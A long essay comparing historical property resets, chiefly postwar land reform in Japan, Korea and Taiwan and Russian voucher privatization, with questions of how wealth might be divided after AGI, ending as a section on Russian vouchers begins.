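# Past property resets at the founding of regimes, and what they suggest for dividing wealth after AGI

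## What is a property reset, and why compare one with the arrival of AGI?

A property reset is a rapid change, made by the state, in who owns a large class of assets, usually when a regime begins. After the Second World War, Japan's government, under American occupation, bought most of the country's rented farmland from landlords and sold it to the tenants who worked it. Russia's first post-Soviet government gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state firms. It offered 148 million of them from October 1992, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. Scholars usually study such episodes separately, as land reform, privatization, currency reform or the abolition of slavery. In each, a government used the law to change the starting allocation (who holds what when the new property rules take effect) within a few years.

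Ordinary taxation differs from a property reset because it changes incomes but mostly leaves ownership alone. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy in which machines do all the essential work. If the state taxes capital income at a rate τ and divides the revenue equally among everyone, the variance of incomes is multiplied by (1 − τ)². A 50 percent tax therefore cuts it to a quarter, while the variance of ownership does not change. Even at 100 percent, when everyone's income is the same, a few people still own the machines. Growiec and colleagues point out that these owners have an incentive to hide their capital or lobby for smaller payments.

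Nationalization makes the state the owner, whereas in Japan the state only passed property on to new owners. Third Bit's *Land to the Landless* (2026) makes this distinction for farmland, contrasting Japan, Korea and Taiwan, which turned tenants into owners, with Stalin and Mao, who abolished private ownership of land. Mao's communes brought on a famine that killed an estimated 30 to 45 million people. The distinction is less clear in China, where the communists first gave land to peasants and collectivized it a few years later.

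Speed also distinguishes a property reset from gradual redistribution. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels present Australia's compulsory pension saving as a model for spreading capital widely. The scheme began in 1992, and the pool is now larger than the country's annual output. But it grew out of contributions from employers and employees over three decades, and nobody had to give up a farm or a factory for it, so it is gradual redistribution at most.

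| Reset | Date | Asset | Who lost | Who received | Compensation | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1946–50 | Rented farmland | Landlords | Tenants | Mostly government bonds, which inflation eroded | Japanese government under US occupation |
| South Korea | 1948–50 | Farmland | Japanese owners, then Korean landlords | Tenants | Bonds for the Korean landlords | US military government, then the new republic |
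| Taiwan | 1949–53 | Farmland | Landlords | Tenants | Bonds payable in crops, and shares in state companies | Nationalist government |
| Russia | 1992–94 | State firms | The state | Managers, employees, citizens with vouchers | None | Yeltsin's government |
| Czechoslovakia | 1992–94 | State firms | The state | Citizens with vouchers, many of them through investment funds | None | Czechoslovak, then Czech government |
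| West Germany | 1948, with a levy from 1952 | Savings and other money claims | Savers and creditors | Debtors and, in relative terms, owners of land, buildings and firms | Later payments out of a levy on surviving wealth (the *Lastenausgleich*, or "equalization of burdens") | Western occupying powers, then the federal government |
| Restitution after communism | From 1990 | Nationalized homes, land and businesses | The state and some current users | Former owners and heirs | Money, bonds or vouchers where the state did not return the property | New parliaments in central and eastern Europe |
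| Britain | 1833–38 | Enslaved people in most British colonies | Slaveholders | The enslaved gained freedom, but no land or money | Cash and government stock, plus years of unpaid labour from the people freed | British Parliament |

Two of these cases fit awkwardly. West Germany's reform reduced the value of money claims but took no buildings or factories, so people who held physical assets came out ahead. British abolition ended the "property" rather than transferring it, and the payment went to the people who had claimed to own others. Both are included mainly for what they show about compensation. The East Asian reforms have drawn the most attention from economists, partly because, as Kim and Wang note, each of the three came before its country's growth took off.

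### Why AGI raises the question

Most people live off their work, and the ability to work is spread fairly evenly, since everyone has one brain and one pair of hands. Capital is spread much less evenly. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives US figures on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. Income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75, and publicly traded shares well over 0.9. This gap has mattered less than it might have because capital has earned only 20 to 40 percent of income in rich countries, and because its returns tend to fall as it accumulates. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as tools become plentiful, workers become scarce by comparison and are paid more. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the work that people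 do, would stop returns from falling this way if it came with capable robots. Machines would stay useful however many there were, and on Trammell's account the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100 percent.

At that point income depends almost entirely on who owns capital. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, income inequality converges on the inequality of capital holdings, and differences in skill stop mattering. Someone who starts with nothing has no wage to save from, and in the extreme version, which Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes, all fortunes grow at the same rate, so relative positions stay fixed. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that each household receives AI labour according to its relative wealth on the day the technology arrives, with a parameter λ setting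 how steeply the allocation rises with wealth. If λ is zero, every household gets one AI worker to replace its own lost labour, while a high λ turns small gaps among the richest into large ones. People dispute this assumption. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owning today's capital guarantees ownership of tomorrow's, which may consist of AI systems, computing power or things nobody can yet name. But those things will also have first owners, and the state may help decide who they are.

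### What the history can inform

Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, are confident that the starting allocation shapes who holds power later. They expect that by the time people need large transfers, the owners of AI may be strong enough to escape taxation, and they cite the Medici and the American robber barons as people who grew rich and then reshaped the rules. They give each example only a few words, so the examples illustrate the claim more than they support it. Land reforms and voucher schemes are better evidence because they have a date, a more or less known allocation, and decades of aftermath to study.

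A second uncertainty is how much of a reset reaches the people it is meant for. Insiders are people with an advantage from their office, job or information, such as managers, officials and bankers. Capture means that they gain ownership or control that the rules meant for others. The official aims of Russian privatization, as Supyan lists them, included sharing out state property on the basis of social justice and creating a huge property-owning middle class. But according to The Moscow Times' *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010), managers got about a fifth of the shares of the big state companies and employees some 40 percent, while only 22 percent of the shares of 16,000 large corporations went through voucher auctions. The writer is not neutral, having advised on the programme and defended the bargain with the managers as unavoidable, but these figures are unflattering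 to the programme. Whether the employees' 40 percent counts as capture is debatable, since they were citizens too and the rules gave them their shares.

Another question is whether compensation wins owners' consent. People about to lose property can fight, hide what they have, or wait for the regime to fall, and in every reset in the table that took assets from private owners, the state paid at least some of them something. There is also a reason to pay owners who are too weak to resist. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that expropriation frightens everyone who watches it, since each of them may be next. His example is the Bolsheviks, who nationalized industry without compensation between 1918 and 1921 and saw the economy collapse. They were also fighting a civil war, requisitioning crops and banning private trade, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems. If Guive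 is right about the mechanism, compensation serves partly to reassure bystanders, but it is expensive and can leave the old owners rich.

### The argument that the first allocation does not matter

A reasonable argument for worrying less about starting points draws on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. His 1960 paper *The Problem of Social Cost* examined disputes such as one between a rancher and a farmer whose crops the rancher's cattle trample. Coase argued that if the two can bargain at no cost, the land ends up in the same use whichever of them the law favours.

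The same reasoning can be applied to a land reform. Suppose a field is worth 100 to the tenant, who farms it well, and 80 to the landlord. If the state gives the field to the tenant, the tenant keeps it. If the state leaves it with the landlord, the tenant can offer to buy it for 90, and both of them gain. On this view, the tenant ends up farming the field whichever of them the state chooses.

The harvest is the same in both cases, but in the second the tenant is poorer by 90 and the landlord richer by 90. Coase's result concerns how people use assets and does not address who should be rich. Someone worried about inequality can accept all of it and still care a great deal about the first allocation. In an economy where nearly all income comes from capital, people would be arguing mostly about who should be rich.

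Even the narrower claim, about use, holds only under conditions that resets seldom meet. The buyer must have wealth or a willing lender. A tenant with no savings cannot offer 90, and about a quarter of Americans today have zero or negative wealth, on Trammell's figures. Both sides also need information. In 1992 the director of a Russian truck factory had a fair idea what its shares were worth, but a pensioner with a voucher did not. Finally, rights must be secure. An anonymous commenter in *Adam Smith's Shortform*, who saw the Czechoslovak privatization, describes managers who moved their firm's assets into a private company they had founded and let the old firm collapse, leaving its shareholders with nothing. This is one person's recollection, but it shows why a share without legal protection is not really a tradable right.

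The remaining condition is that ownership must carry no political power. If owning land helps a family write the land laws, the price of a field doesn't reflect how the sale affects everyone else. A landlord may also refuse 90 for a field worth 80 because a seat in parliament comes with it.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) raise a challenge similar to Coase's for people who want the state to hand out shares in AI. They ask why the state shouldn't give everyone cash instead and let those who want capital buy it. They see three possible replies. People might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated control of capital might harm people who have no part in the trade. And large investors can get into deals that small ones cannot, so a public fund might do better than millions of separate savers. Trammell and Ho leave it to others to weigh these replies. The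 one about concentrated control seems the hardest to answer, because it would still hold if every citizen were prudent, well informed and comfortably off.

Trade can also undo an allocation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a Britain in which a foreign company owns the AI and collects a rent of about 13 percent of output. The company spends the rent on British shares, and through ordinary purchases it ends up with roughly 70 percent of the domestic capital stock. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to forbid the trades on which the Coasean argument relies. They hold that under universal basic capital, a policy of giving everyone income-producing assets, people must not be able to sell their stakes or accumulate other people's, or the effect on inequality would collapse. Past governments differed on whether to restrict such trades. Japan passed a law to stop landlords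 from rebuilding their estates, whereas Russians could sell their vouchers for cash the day they arrived.

### Which precedents writers on AI have used

Writers on AI have mostly looked to precedents other than property resets. Sanders, who wants a one-time tax payable in stock, cites Norway's oil fund and Alaska's oil dividend in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. Fortune (2026) also cites Alaska, along with New Mexico and Wyoming. Berggruen and Gardels cite Norway, Alaska, Singapore's provident fund and a British scheme of savings accounts for children. Huang and Manning favour the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, housing and business loans. East Asian land reform, the voucher schemes and the German reform of 1948 do not appear in Sanders, Berggruen and Gardels, Huang and Manning, or Trammell and Ho.

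The preference is understandable. Norway and Alaska shared out money from oil that belonged to the public from the start, so they didn't have to take it from private owners, whereas AI companies already have shareholders.

CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026), by Navin Girishankar, comes closest to a reset. Its model is the Homestead Act of 1862, which transferred 270 million acres of public land to American settlers. Much of that land was public only because the United States had taken it from Native peoples, as Girishankar acknowledges in passing.

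People who worry about losing property, rather than sharing it, cite grimmer precedents. Guive adds the removal of the Cherokees to the Bolshevik example, and Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, sees the colonial devastation of indigenous societies as the closest parallel to a worst case for AGI. In a remark that appears in *Dos Capital*, Oliver Habryka objects that property has not held up against changes of this size, but he names no cases. Land reform does come up in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. The comment lists it, in quotation marks, between conquest and communism as something that typically happens to industrializing countries.

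## How did Japan, Korea and Taiwan turn tenants into owners, and what followed?

In April 1946 two thirds of Japan's farm households rented some or all of the land they worked, and 29 percent rented nearly all of it. *Land Reform in Japan* (Grad, 1948) describes the power landlords had in the villages. They could evict tenants at will. Most tenants rented small plots from several landlords at once and had no bargaining power, because showing disrespect to one landlord angered them all. Landlords also served as mayors, sat in the prefectural assemblies and won seats in parliament with their tenants' votes. But custom obliged them to lower the rent after a bad harvest. In an ordinary year the rent took 50 to 60 percent of the crop, according to *A Taste of Communists’ Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025).

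Korea and Taiwan had been Japanese colonies until 1945, and tenancy was at least as common there. Park (2013), in *Land Reform in Korea*, puts tenants at 86 percent of Korean farm households in 1945, working 64 percent of the farmland. They usually handed over half their crop. For Taiwan, Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, cite a 1948 survey in which rents averaged 56.8 percent of the yield. But some Taiwanese historians argue that by the end of Japanese rule, rents had been moderate and contracts increasingly formal.

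All three governments set a retention limit (the most land an owner could keep), made owners sell the rest, and passed it on to the tenants already working it, so hardly anyone had to move. The governments differed a good deal in how they set prices and the form of payment they used, and landlords' losses depended mostly on those two choices.

### Japan: a second law, and a price that inflation destroyed

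The first land reform bill that Japan's parliament passed was weak. In the autumn of 1945 officials under Hiroo Wada at the agriculture ministry drafted a bill that would have let each landlord keep three cho (about three hectares). They expected it to transfer 1.5 million of the country's 2.6 million hectares of rented land. The cabinet raised the limit to five hectares, which cut the figure to 0.95 million. The limit applied to each person rather than each family, so a landlord could divide an estate among relatives. The bill also let landlords and tenants negotiate sales between themselves. The two parties that dominated parliament still thought it too radical. On 9 December General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the American occupation, ordered the government to present a land reform plan by the following March. Parliament then passed the bill, apparently hoping that it would satisfy him,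 but his staff rejected it.

The law of October 1946 was largely their work. Landlords who lived outside the village or town where their land lay counted as absentees and had to sell all of it. Resident landlords could keep about one hectare of rented-out land, with local limits from 0.6 hectares in Hiroshima to 1.5 in Aomori, and four hectares on the northern island of Hokkaido. Farmers who worked their own land could generally keep three hectares, or more if the family managed without hired labour. Grad mentions a Mr. Ambe of Fukaya, who owned 40 hectares in and around the town. He could keep one hectare inside the town limits but had to give up every field in the surrounding villages, including some that were closer to his house. A farmer who took a job in the city and let a neighbour work his fifth of a hectare was also an absentee, and he lost the land. Hundreds of thousands of landlords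 were small owners like this, hardly better off than their tenants.

Japanese landlords had about a year's warning of the land reform, and used it to demand land back from their tenants. The agriculture ministry estimated that they made 250,000 such demands between August 1945 and June 1946. Legislators therefore backdated the law to 23 November 1945, the day the newspapers reported the cabinet's plan. Officials had to go by who was farming each plot on that day, and anyone who had evicted a tenant since then was supposed to give the land back, but this did not always happen. One Tokyo landowner secretly sold fields in the village of Nakaze at more than ten times the official price and kept two hectares for himself. His evicted tenants appealed to the American army.

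More than 11,000 village land commissions decided which plots the state would buy and who would get them. Farmers elected five tenants, three landlords and two owner-cultivators to each commission, and up to three more members could be appointed. Grad objected to giving landlords three seats in a body whose purpose was to abolish them. Commissioners received no pay, so many poor farmers declined to serve, and he had no doubt that secret donations influenced some of those who did. Williamson (1951), in *Land Reform in Japan*, gives the commissions the main credit for the reform's success. He had been a senior agricultural official in the occupation, so he was not a neutral judge, but the commissions did get through an impressive amount of work. About 30 million parcels changed hands. Clerks had to make some 60 million entries in the land registers, because each parcel went first to the state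 and then to the new owner, and they had nearly finished by March 1950.

The Japanese government fixed the price of a paddy field at 40 times its official rental value, and of a dry field at 48 times. An average tenth of a hectare cost 760 yen if it was paddy and about 450 yen if it was dry land. The state also paid landlords a subsidy on the first few hectares, which raised the amount they received for paddy to about 980 yen. Landlords were paid mostly in government bonds, which earned a little over 3.6 percent interest and ran for 24 years, or up to 30 by some accounts. Tenants could spread their payments over a similar period, but most finished within a year or two (Kitamura 2022, *Tillers of Prosperity*).

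Inflation made this possible, and the rice prices in Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform* show how severe it was. When officials worked out the land price in the autumn of 1945, the government price of rice was one yen a kilogram. The 760 yen set for a tenth of a hectare of paddy would have bought 760 kilograms, about two and a half years' harvest from that plot. By 1949 rice was about 31 yen a kilogram, so the landlord's 760 yen bought only 25 kilograms, a loss of 97 percent of its value in rice. In 1950 the price passed 41 yen, and a tenant could have paid for the field with about 6 percent of one year's crop. Ouchi concludes that the state in effect expropriated the landlords without compensation.

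The price had been low to begin with. During the war the government had paid landlords much less for rice than it paid the people who grew it. Kawano's *Economic Significance of the Land Reform in Japan* says that officials derived the land price from the landlords' rate of 55 yen, and that land would have cost about three times as much if they had used the growers' rate of 150 yen. Williamson, however, says the ceiling was close to the market price when the government set it. It's hard to know what a market price would mean here, since the government had frozen land prices in 1939 and recognized no others. Grad reports that in 1937, before the freeze, a paddy field sold for nearly nine times the value of its annual crop.

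Nobody seems to have planned to ruin the landlords in quite this way. Grad thinks that legislators paid little attention to the price because they expected the reform to fail, as earlier ones had, and that the American experts foresaw the outcome but had no special sympathy for landlords. The government could have issued bonds payable in rice, but the reformers regarded payments in kind as medieval and wanted to end them. When landlords later asked for a higher price, the government refused. Williamson gives its reasons: owners would have held out for further increases, those who had sold early would have had a grievance, and the extra money would have fed inflation. The first two are good arguments against raising a price halfway through a reform, but not against fixing it in rice from the start.

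Japanese landlords sued, claiming that the reform violated their constitutional property rights. The Supreme Court ruled against them, accepting the controlled price as just compensation. The leading judgment dates from December 1953, although Ouchi puts the ruling in 1956. Parliament nevertheless voted a further payment to former landlords in 1965, some 18 years after the first transfers. By then many had found other livelihoods. Landlords' families had more schooling than their neighbours, and Ouchi describes them moving into professions, village offices and farm cooperatives, though some fell into poverty.

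### Korea: five years of payments, interrupted by war

In Korea the American military government began with farmland that had belonged to Japanese owners. Tenants received nearly 30 percent of all tenanted land before the new republic took any land from Korean landlords. The republic passed its own land reform law in 1949 and put it into effect on 10 April 1950. Households could keep up to three hectares if they farmed the land themselves, while absentee owners and people who did not farm had to give up all of theirs. As in Japan, local farmland committees carried out the reform.

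*Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Kim and Lee, 2025) describes the terms of Korea's reform. The state promised landlords 150 percent of an average year's crop, in five annual payments. Tenants owed the state the same amount, so they paid 30 percent of a crop each year instead of the half they had been paying in rent. After five years they owned the land, but until then they could not sell it, give it away or mortgage it. The law also banned farm tenancy permanently, though some tenancy continued illegally. Enforcement was weaker than in Japan, and by 1960 officials had redistributed only 62 percent of the land the law covered.

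North Korea invaded eleven weeks after the law took effect. The landlords' bonds stated an amount of grain, which should have protected landlords from inflation. But the government redeemed the bonds in currency at the official grain price, which fell far behind the market price during the war, and it often paid late. Many landlords sold their bonds for a fraction of face value. Kim and Lee suppose that compensation at least saved landlords from losing most of their wealth, and in their economic model the state pays it in full. This overstates what landlords who sold their bonds during the war received.

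### Taiwan: a rent cap, public land, then the landlords' land

Taiwan's Nationalist government, which had retreated to the island after losing the Chinese civil war, reformed land ownership in three steps. In 1949 it capped rents at 37.5 percent of the annual yield, which officials assessed by sorting land into 26 grades. Leases had to be in writing and last at least six years, and committees of tenants and landlords settled disputes. On a field that yielded 1,000 kilograms, a tenant who had been paying the average rent in the 1948 survey would have kept 625 kilograms, up from 432. By the end of the year, about 300,000 households had signed new leases.

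From 1951 Taiwan's government sold public land, most of which it had confiscated from departing Japanese owners, chiefly four sugar companies. Buyers paid two and a half times the annual yield, in crops, over twenty half-yearly instalments. Their yearly payments came to a quarter of a normal harvest, which was less than the new maximum rent. About 140,000 households bought land, with an average of half a hectare each.

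The third step, the land-to-the-tiller law of 1953, applied to private landlords. They could keep about three hectares of average paddy or six of dry land. The state took the rest, about 139,000 hectares, and sold it to 195,000 tenant households. The price was again two and a half harvests, payable over ten years. To keep new estates from forming, the state barred buyers from reselling for ten years unless they had finished paying, and officials made regular checks.

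Chiang and colleagues estimate that the tenants paid about 32 percent of the land's market value. No land prices survive for 1953, so they start from 1927, when paddy land sold for 6.6 times its annual output. The official price was 2.5 times annual output, but it was based on older, smaller harvests. In one county, harvests grew by about 19 percent between 1948 and 1952. Dividing 2.5 by 6.6 and again by 1.19 gives 0.32. The 1927 price is the weak point of the estimate, partly because the rent cap of 1949 must have made land less valuable to anyone who meant to rent it out. The tenants certainly got cheap credit, though, paying 4 percent real interest when banks charged about 12 and informal lenders 27.

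The law broke up shared family property at least as much as it broke up great estates, so the word "landlord" is a little misleading here. Nearly 100,000 hectares of the land the state took came from some 87,000 joint owners, many of them relatives who had held a family's fields together. Kim and Wang note that historians often overlook this.

Landlords in Taiwan received about 70 percent of their compensation in land bonds payable in rice and sweet potatoes, and 30 percent in shares of four state companies, which made cement, paper and other goods. Paying in crops protected the bonds from the kind of inflation that had eroded landlords' compensation in Japan. But according to Chiang and colleagues, the government overvalued both the bonds and the shares when it issued them, and ordinary holders found it hard to turn them into cash because there was no public market for either.

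Kim and Wang doubt the popular story that these shares turned Taiwan's landlords into industrialists. They cite research showing that after 1954 people from the island's prewar local elites, rather than compensated landlords, dominated the companies' boards, and they report that such elites soon bought up the shares. The evidence about the boards is indirect, because board members don't necessarily own large stakes. Still, it fits what one would expect when thousands of people receive a few shares that they can't easily sell or value, and a few people with money and connections are willing to buy. If Kim and Wang are right, tenants got the land, as the law intended, but insiders got much of the industrial property.

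Writers on all three reforms sometimes mix up shares of land and shares of households, which can differ widely:

| | Farmland under tenancy | Farm households that were tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 46% in 1945, 10% in 1950 (Kawano) | 28% before, 5% after, counting only those who rented nearly all their land (Kawano) |
| South Korea | 64% in 1945 (Park); officials had moved 62% of the land covered by the 1950 law by 1960 (Kim and Lee) | 86% in 1945 (Park) |
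| Taiwan | 41% before the 1953 law, 10% after (Chiang and colleagues) | 36% in 1950, 22% in 1961 (Kim and Wang) |

The two measures give rather different pictures of Taiwan. More than a fifth of farm households there were still tenants in 1961, presumably on very small plots.

### Why the landlords could not stop it

The occupying army is the obvious explanation for Japan's land reform. The bill of December 1945 gives a fair idea of what the country's politicians would have done if the Americans had merely asked for a reform and gone home. Grad points out that Japan's own wartime government had also weakened the landlords. To secure food for the army, it made tenants deliver the rent rice directly to the state, which then paid the landlord at a fixed price. By the end of 1945 landlords were getting less than a fifth of what growers received for the same rice, so they had lost most of the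 income from their land before the reform took it. They had protested little, since the loss counted as a patriotic sacrifice.

The Nationalists in Taiwan had no ties to the local landlords. They had also just lost mainland China to a party that promised land to the peasants, and in 1951 their leader, Chiang Kai-shek, told senior members to study how the communists had done it. The reform met little resistance, according to a paper by Chiang and colleagues. Fear may have been part of the reason, since the regime had killed an estimated 10,000 people while putting down an uprising in 1947, and the island was under martial law. Kim and Wang cite evidence that the regime also wanted to secure rice for its troops.

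The United States paid for much of the Taiwanese programme and pressed for reform in all three places to compete with communism. The most persistent advocate was Wolf Ladejinsky, an American agricultural economist who helped design Japan's reform and then advised several other Asian governments. He argued for taking land by law and with compensation, as an alternative to the violent reforms in North Korea and China. In Taiwan he appealed directly to Chiang Kai-shek to sell the sugar company's land to its tenants, and the government eventually ordered the sale. But American advice was not enough by itself. Similar programmes were only partly carried out in the Philippines, India and South Vietnam, where landlords had close ties to people in government.

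### Did the new owners grow more?

The usual economic argument for giving land to tenants concerns their incentives. A tenant who hands over half of the crop bears the whole cost of extra work and keeps half of what it produces, so he stops working sooner than an owner would. Economists call this Marshallian inefficiency, after Alfred Marshall. Kim and Lee illustrate it with a farm whose output is

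y = z · l^0.2 · e^0.5,

where l is land, e is effort and z is the farmer's skill. Effort costs the farmer e². An owner chooses the effort that maximizes y − e², and a tenant who keeps a share s of the crop maximizes s·y − e². Solving both for the same plot, the tenant's effort is s^(2/3) times the owner's, and his output is s^(1/3) times as large. With s at one half, he works 37 percent less and grows 21 percent less. These exact numbers depend on the formula, which they chose for illustration.

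Kim and Lee looked for the effect in Korea by comparing 125 counties. Because the reform abolished tenancy, it changed most where tenancy had been most common. They measured the share of tenanted land in the late 1930s and the change in rice yields between 1933 and 1960. Where the share had been 10 percentage points higher, yields grew by about 5 percentage points more. Using a more elaborate version of the model, they estimate that the reform raised farm output per hectare by 9 percent overall. The comparison accounts for each county's earlier yields and population growth, but it can't rule out other causes over those 27 years, which included the end of colonial rule and a devastating war. For example, if flat rice-growing areas had more tenants and also more to gain from postwar fertilizer, some of the fertilizer's effect would be wrongly attributed to the reform.

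In Kim and Lee's model, the reform lowers output if tenants had been keeping 80 percent of the crop instead of half, because there is little inefficiency to remove and the three-hectare limit holds back the best farmers. This matters for Japan and Taiwan, where most tenants owed a fixed quantity of rice rather than a share of the crop. Kawano's figures show crop-sharing and other unusual arrangements on less than 1 percent of Japan's tenanted land, and Kim and Wang say that writers who describe Taiwanese tenants as sharecroppers have misread the contracts. A tenant with a fixed rent keeps every additional sack, just as an owner does, so there is no strong reason to expect ownership to raise his next rice harvest. He may still hesitate to plant fruit trees or dig drains on land he could lose next year, and Japanese tenants did work a much smaller share of orchards than of rice fields.

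Breaking up landlords' holdings in Taiwan doesn't seem to have raised rice yields. Yields rose by more than 40 percent from 1950 to 1961, and earlier scholars gave land reform much of the credit. Kim and Wang tested this claim in about 250 townships. Townships with more reform also differed from the others in other ways, so the researchers looked for variation in reform that was unrelated to a township's prospects. For the public land sales, they used the share of land that Japanese owners had held in 1941. For the 1953 law, they compared the amount of land in holdings just above the three-hectare limit, where the state could take some of it, with the amount in holdings just below.

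Kim and Wang found that the public land sales raised rice yields by about 6 percent in the average township, at most a sixth of the decade's growth. This gain seems to have had little to do with pride of ownership. Farmers on the sugar companies' land had been under pressure to grow cane, and many switched to a second crop of rice once they owned the land. The famous 1953 law had no detectable effect on yields, but it shrank farms. In the average township, the median farm lost about 0.3 of its 0.5 hectares. The remaining land grew less rice than one adult needs in a year, and family members, mainly women, went to work in factories. Kim and Wang attribute most of the growth in yields to better rice varieties and to fertilizer, whose use per hectare nearly doubled. American aid helped pay for both.

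The evidence from Japan is more divided. Kawano found no clear gain in farm productivity in the first few years, from 1951 to 1954, but he did find a large transfer of income. Disposable income per person on former tenants' farms was 43 percent higher, after adjusting for prices, than on comparable tenant farms in the mid-1930s, and the families spent all of the increase. On farms whose farmers had always owned their land, income rose only 4 percent. The legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer goes further and calls the reform's economic success a fable. In his data, productivity afterwards grew slowest in the areas where the most land changed hands. His explanation is that a lease is a form of credit from a landlord who knows the farmer and can judge him, and that restricting leases forced farmers to rely on banks, which knew them less well.

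Kitamura studies a later period and reaches a more favorable conclusion. When cheap power tillers became available in the late 1950s, farmers in municipalities with more owner-farming bought many more of them. Young people left those places in greater numbers, and farm incomes rose. The effects were larger where more farmers belonged to agricultural cooperatives, the main lenders, so one likely reason is that owners could use their land as security for loans. This is nearly the opposite of Ramseyer's view of credit. Kitamura also estimates that if capital had remained as scarce in farming as it was before the war, Japan's output per worker would have been 1 percent lower each year between 1947 and 1965. That figure covers everything that brought capital into farming, including the new machines, so it is better read as an upper limit on the reform's contribution. In the 1960s, Ouchi was already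 worried that the reform had left Japan with millions of farms too small for a modern economy.

Korean primary enrolment rose from 22 percent in 1938 to 61 percent in 1955, but Kim and Lee's regressions tie little of this growth to land reform. A larger effect might be expected, because families who no longer pay half their crop in rent can more easily afford school fees and do without a child's labour. In counties where tenancy had been 10 percentage points more common, primary enrolment rose by between 0.3 and 1.1 points more, and only one of the three estimates is even marginally significant. For secondary schools the difference was 0.6 to 1.2 points, on somewhat firmer evidence. In Kim and Lee's model, the reform accounts for about a third of the growth in primary enrolment, nearly all of it among families who had owned no land. But the model rests on assumptions about what schooling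 cost and what parents wanted, so the regressions' weak results probably deserve more weight.

### How the new owners voted

The Americans had backed land reform mainly for political reasons, and its political results look better. Chiang and colleagues compared the share of households that received land in 6,408 Japanese villages, towns and cities with the results of the 1955 election, controlling for how each place had voted in 1947, before the transfers began. Where the share of recipients was one standard deviation (24.5 percentage points) higher, the two main conservative parties' vote was 1.47 points higher and the Socialists' was 1.52 points lower. The Communist vote, which was only 1 percent by then, barely differed. In the average locality, 49 percent of households received land, so if the relationship is a straight line, the reform accounted for about 3 of the 13 points the right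 gained between the two elections.

Chiang and colleagues also tried to isolate the reform's effect by using flat terrain, which had encouraged tenancy, as a source of variation. This made the estimates four to six times as large, or 6 to 9 points for each standard deviation. They take this as confirmation, but a gap that large could equally mean that flat places became more conservative for other reasons, such as better railways or more trade. The earlier, smaller estimate seems safer.

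A 1955 survey shows the same tendency in families. Tenant farmers' sons were 6 percentage points more likely than other men their age to prefer the conservatives, or about 10 points if the comparison leaves out the sons of farmers who owned their land. Chiang and colleagues present this as an effect passed from one generation to the next. But the men were between 20 and 45, and the transfers had ended only about five years earlier, so the survey gives little evidence of how long the effect lasted.

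Chiang and colleagues consider three explanations for why receiving land would make people conservative. The first is gratitude. It doesn't explain Japan well, because the Socialists had supported the reform and led the government during part of it, but then lost votes in the places that benefited most. Grad's account makes gratitude even less plausible, because the parties that tried to weaken the first bill were on the right. The second explanation is that owning property makes people believe in markets. In 1984 and 1990, Taiwanese survey respondents answered questions about whether everyone benefits when the rich earn more, and whether company profits are the best way to raise living standards. People in townships with more land reform gave much the same answers as everyone else.

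The third explanation is that people who have just received property want to keep it, so they dislike upheaval. In the same series of surveys, people in townships with more recipients were more likely to agree that opposition parties make politics chaotic, especially if they were over 50 and could remember the reform. People in townships where more households had lost land were less likely to agree. Chiang and colleagues favour this explanation, the only one of the three their data support. But they had no such surveys for Japan, and the Taiwanese respondents answered 30 or 40 years after the reform, many of them after decades under martial law.

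Unlike the Japanese data, the Taiwanese data also cover households that lost land. In four elections between 1972 and 1980, the Nationalists' vote share was about 0.5 points higher for each additional percentage point of households that had received land. It was about 0.7 points lower for each additional percentage point that had lost land, though this estimate is less certain. In an average township, where 18 percent of households had gained land and nearly 10 percent had lost it, these estimates imply that the party gained about 9 points and lost about 7. Chiang and colleagues cannot statistically distinguish the difference from zero.

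## Why did Russia's privatization vouchers not spread ownership?

Tenants in Japan, Korea and Taiwan received the fields they already worked. Russia privatized most of its factories in much the same way, by favoring the people who already worked in them, which did little for people who worked elsewhere. By the time the public could bid for a firm with vouchers, its managers and workers had usually taken more than half of the shares.

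Anatoly Chubais took over the state property committee in October 1991, when the government had no privatization programme and had not agreed that it needed one. *Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) is the fullest early account of what followed. Boycko was one of Chubais's top advisers, and Shleifer and Vishny had supplied some of the ideas, so all three knew the programme well and wanted it to succeed.

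The committee began by sorting firms. Small shops went to local governments, which sold them mostly for cash. Makers of textiles, food and furniture had to privatize. Major firms in natural resources or defence could do so only with the consent of the whole government, which they could seldom get in 1993. In June 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered most large and medium-sized firms to re-register as joint-stock companies, with the state holding all the shares at first.

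Workers and managers then chose among three packages of benefits, illustrated here for a firm with 1,000 shares. Under the first option, workers received 250 nonvoting shares free. Top managers could buy 50 shares at a nominal price, and workers and managers could later get another 100 at a discount. Under the second option, workers and managers together could buy 510 voting shares, and 50 more later. They paid 1.7 times the July 1992 book value of the firm's assets, which was very cheap when prices were rising so fast. They could also pay in installments, or use vouchers or the firm's retained earnings. The third option, which the managers' lobby had pushed through parliament, let managers buy up to 400 shares very cheaply if they promised to keep the firm out of bankruptcy.

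By July 1993, 78 percent of the firms that had registered had taken the second option, 21 percent the first and about 1 percent the third. Workers usually said they wanted 51 percent because outsiders might otherwise take control. Firms took the first option mainly when the plant was too valuable for workers to afford half of it, or when managers got on so badly with workers that they feared giving them votes.

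### What a voucher fetched, and what it bought

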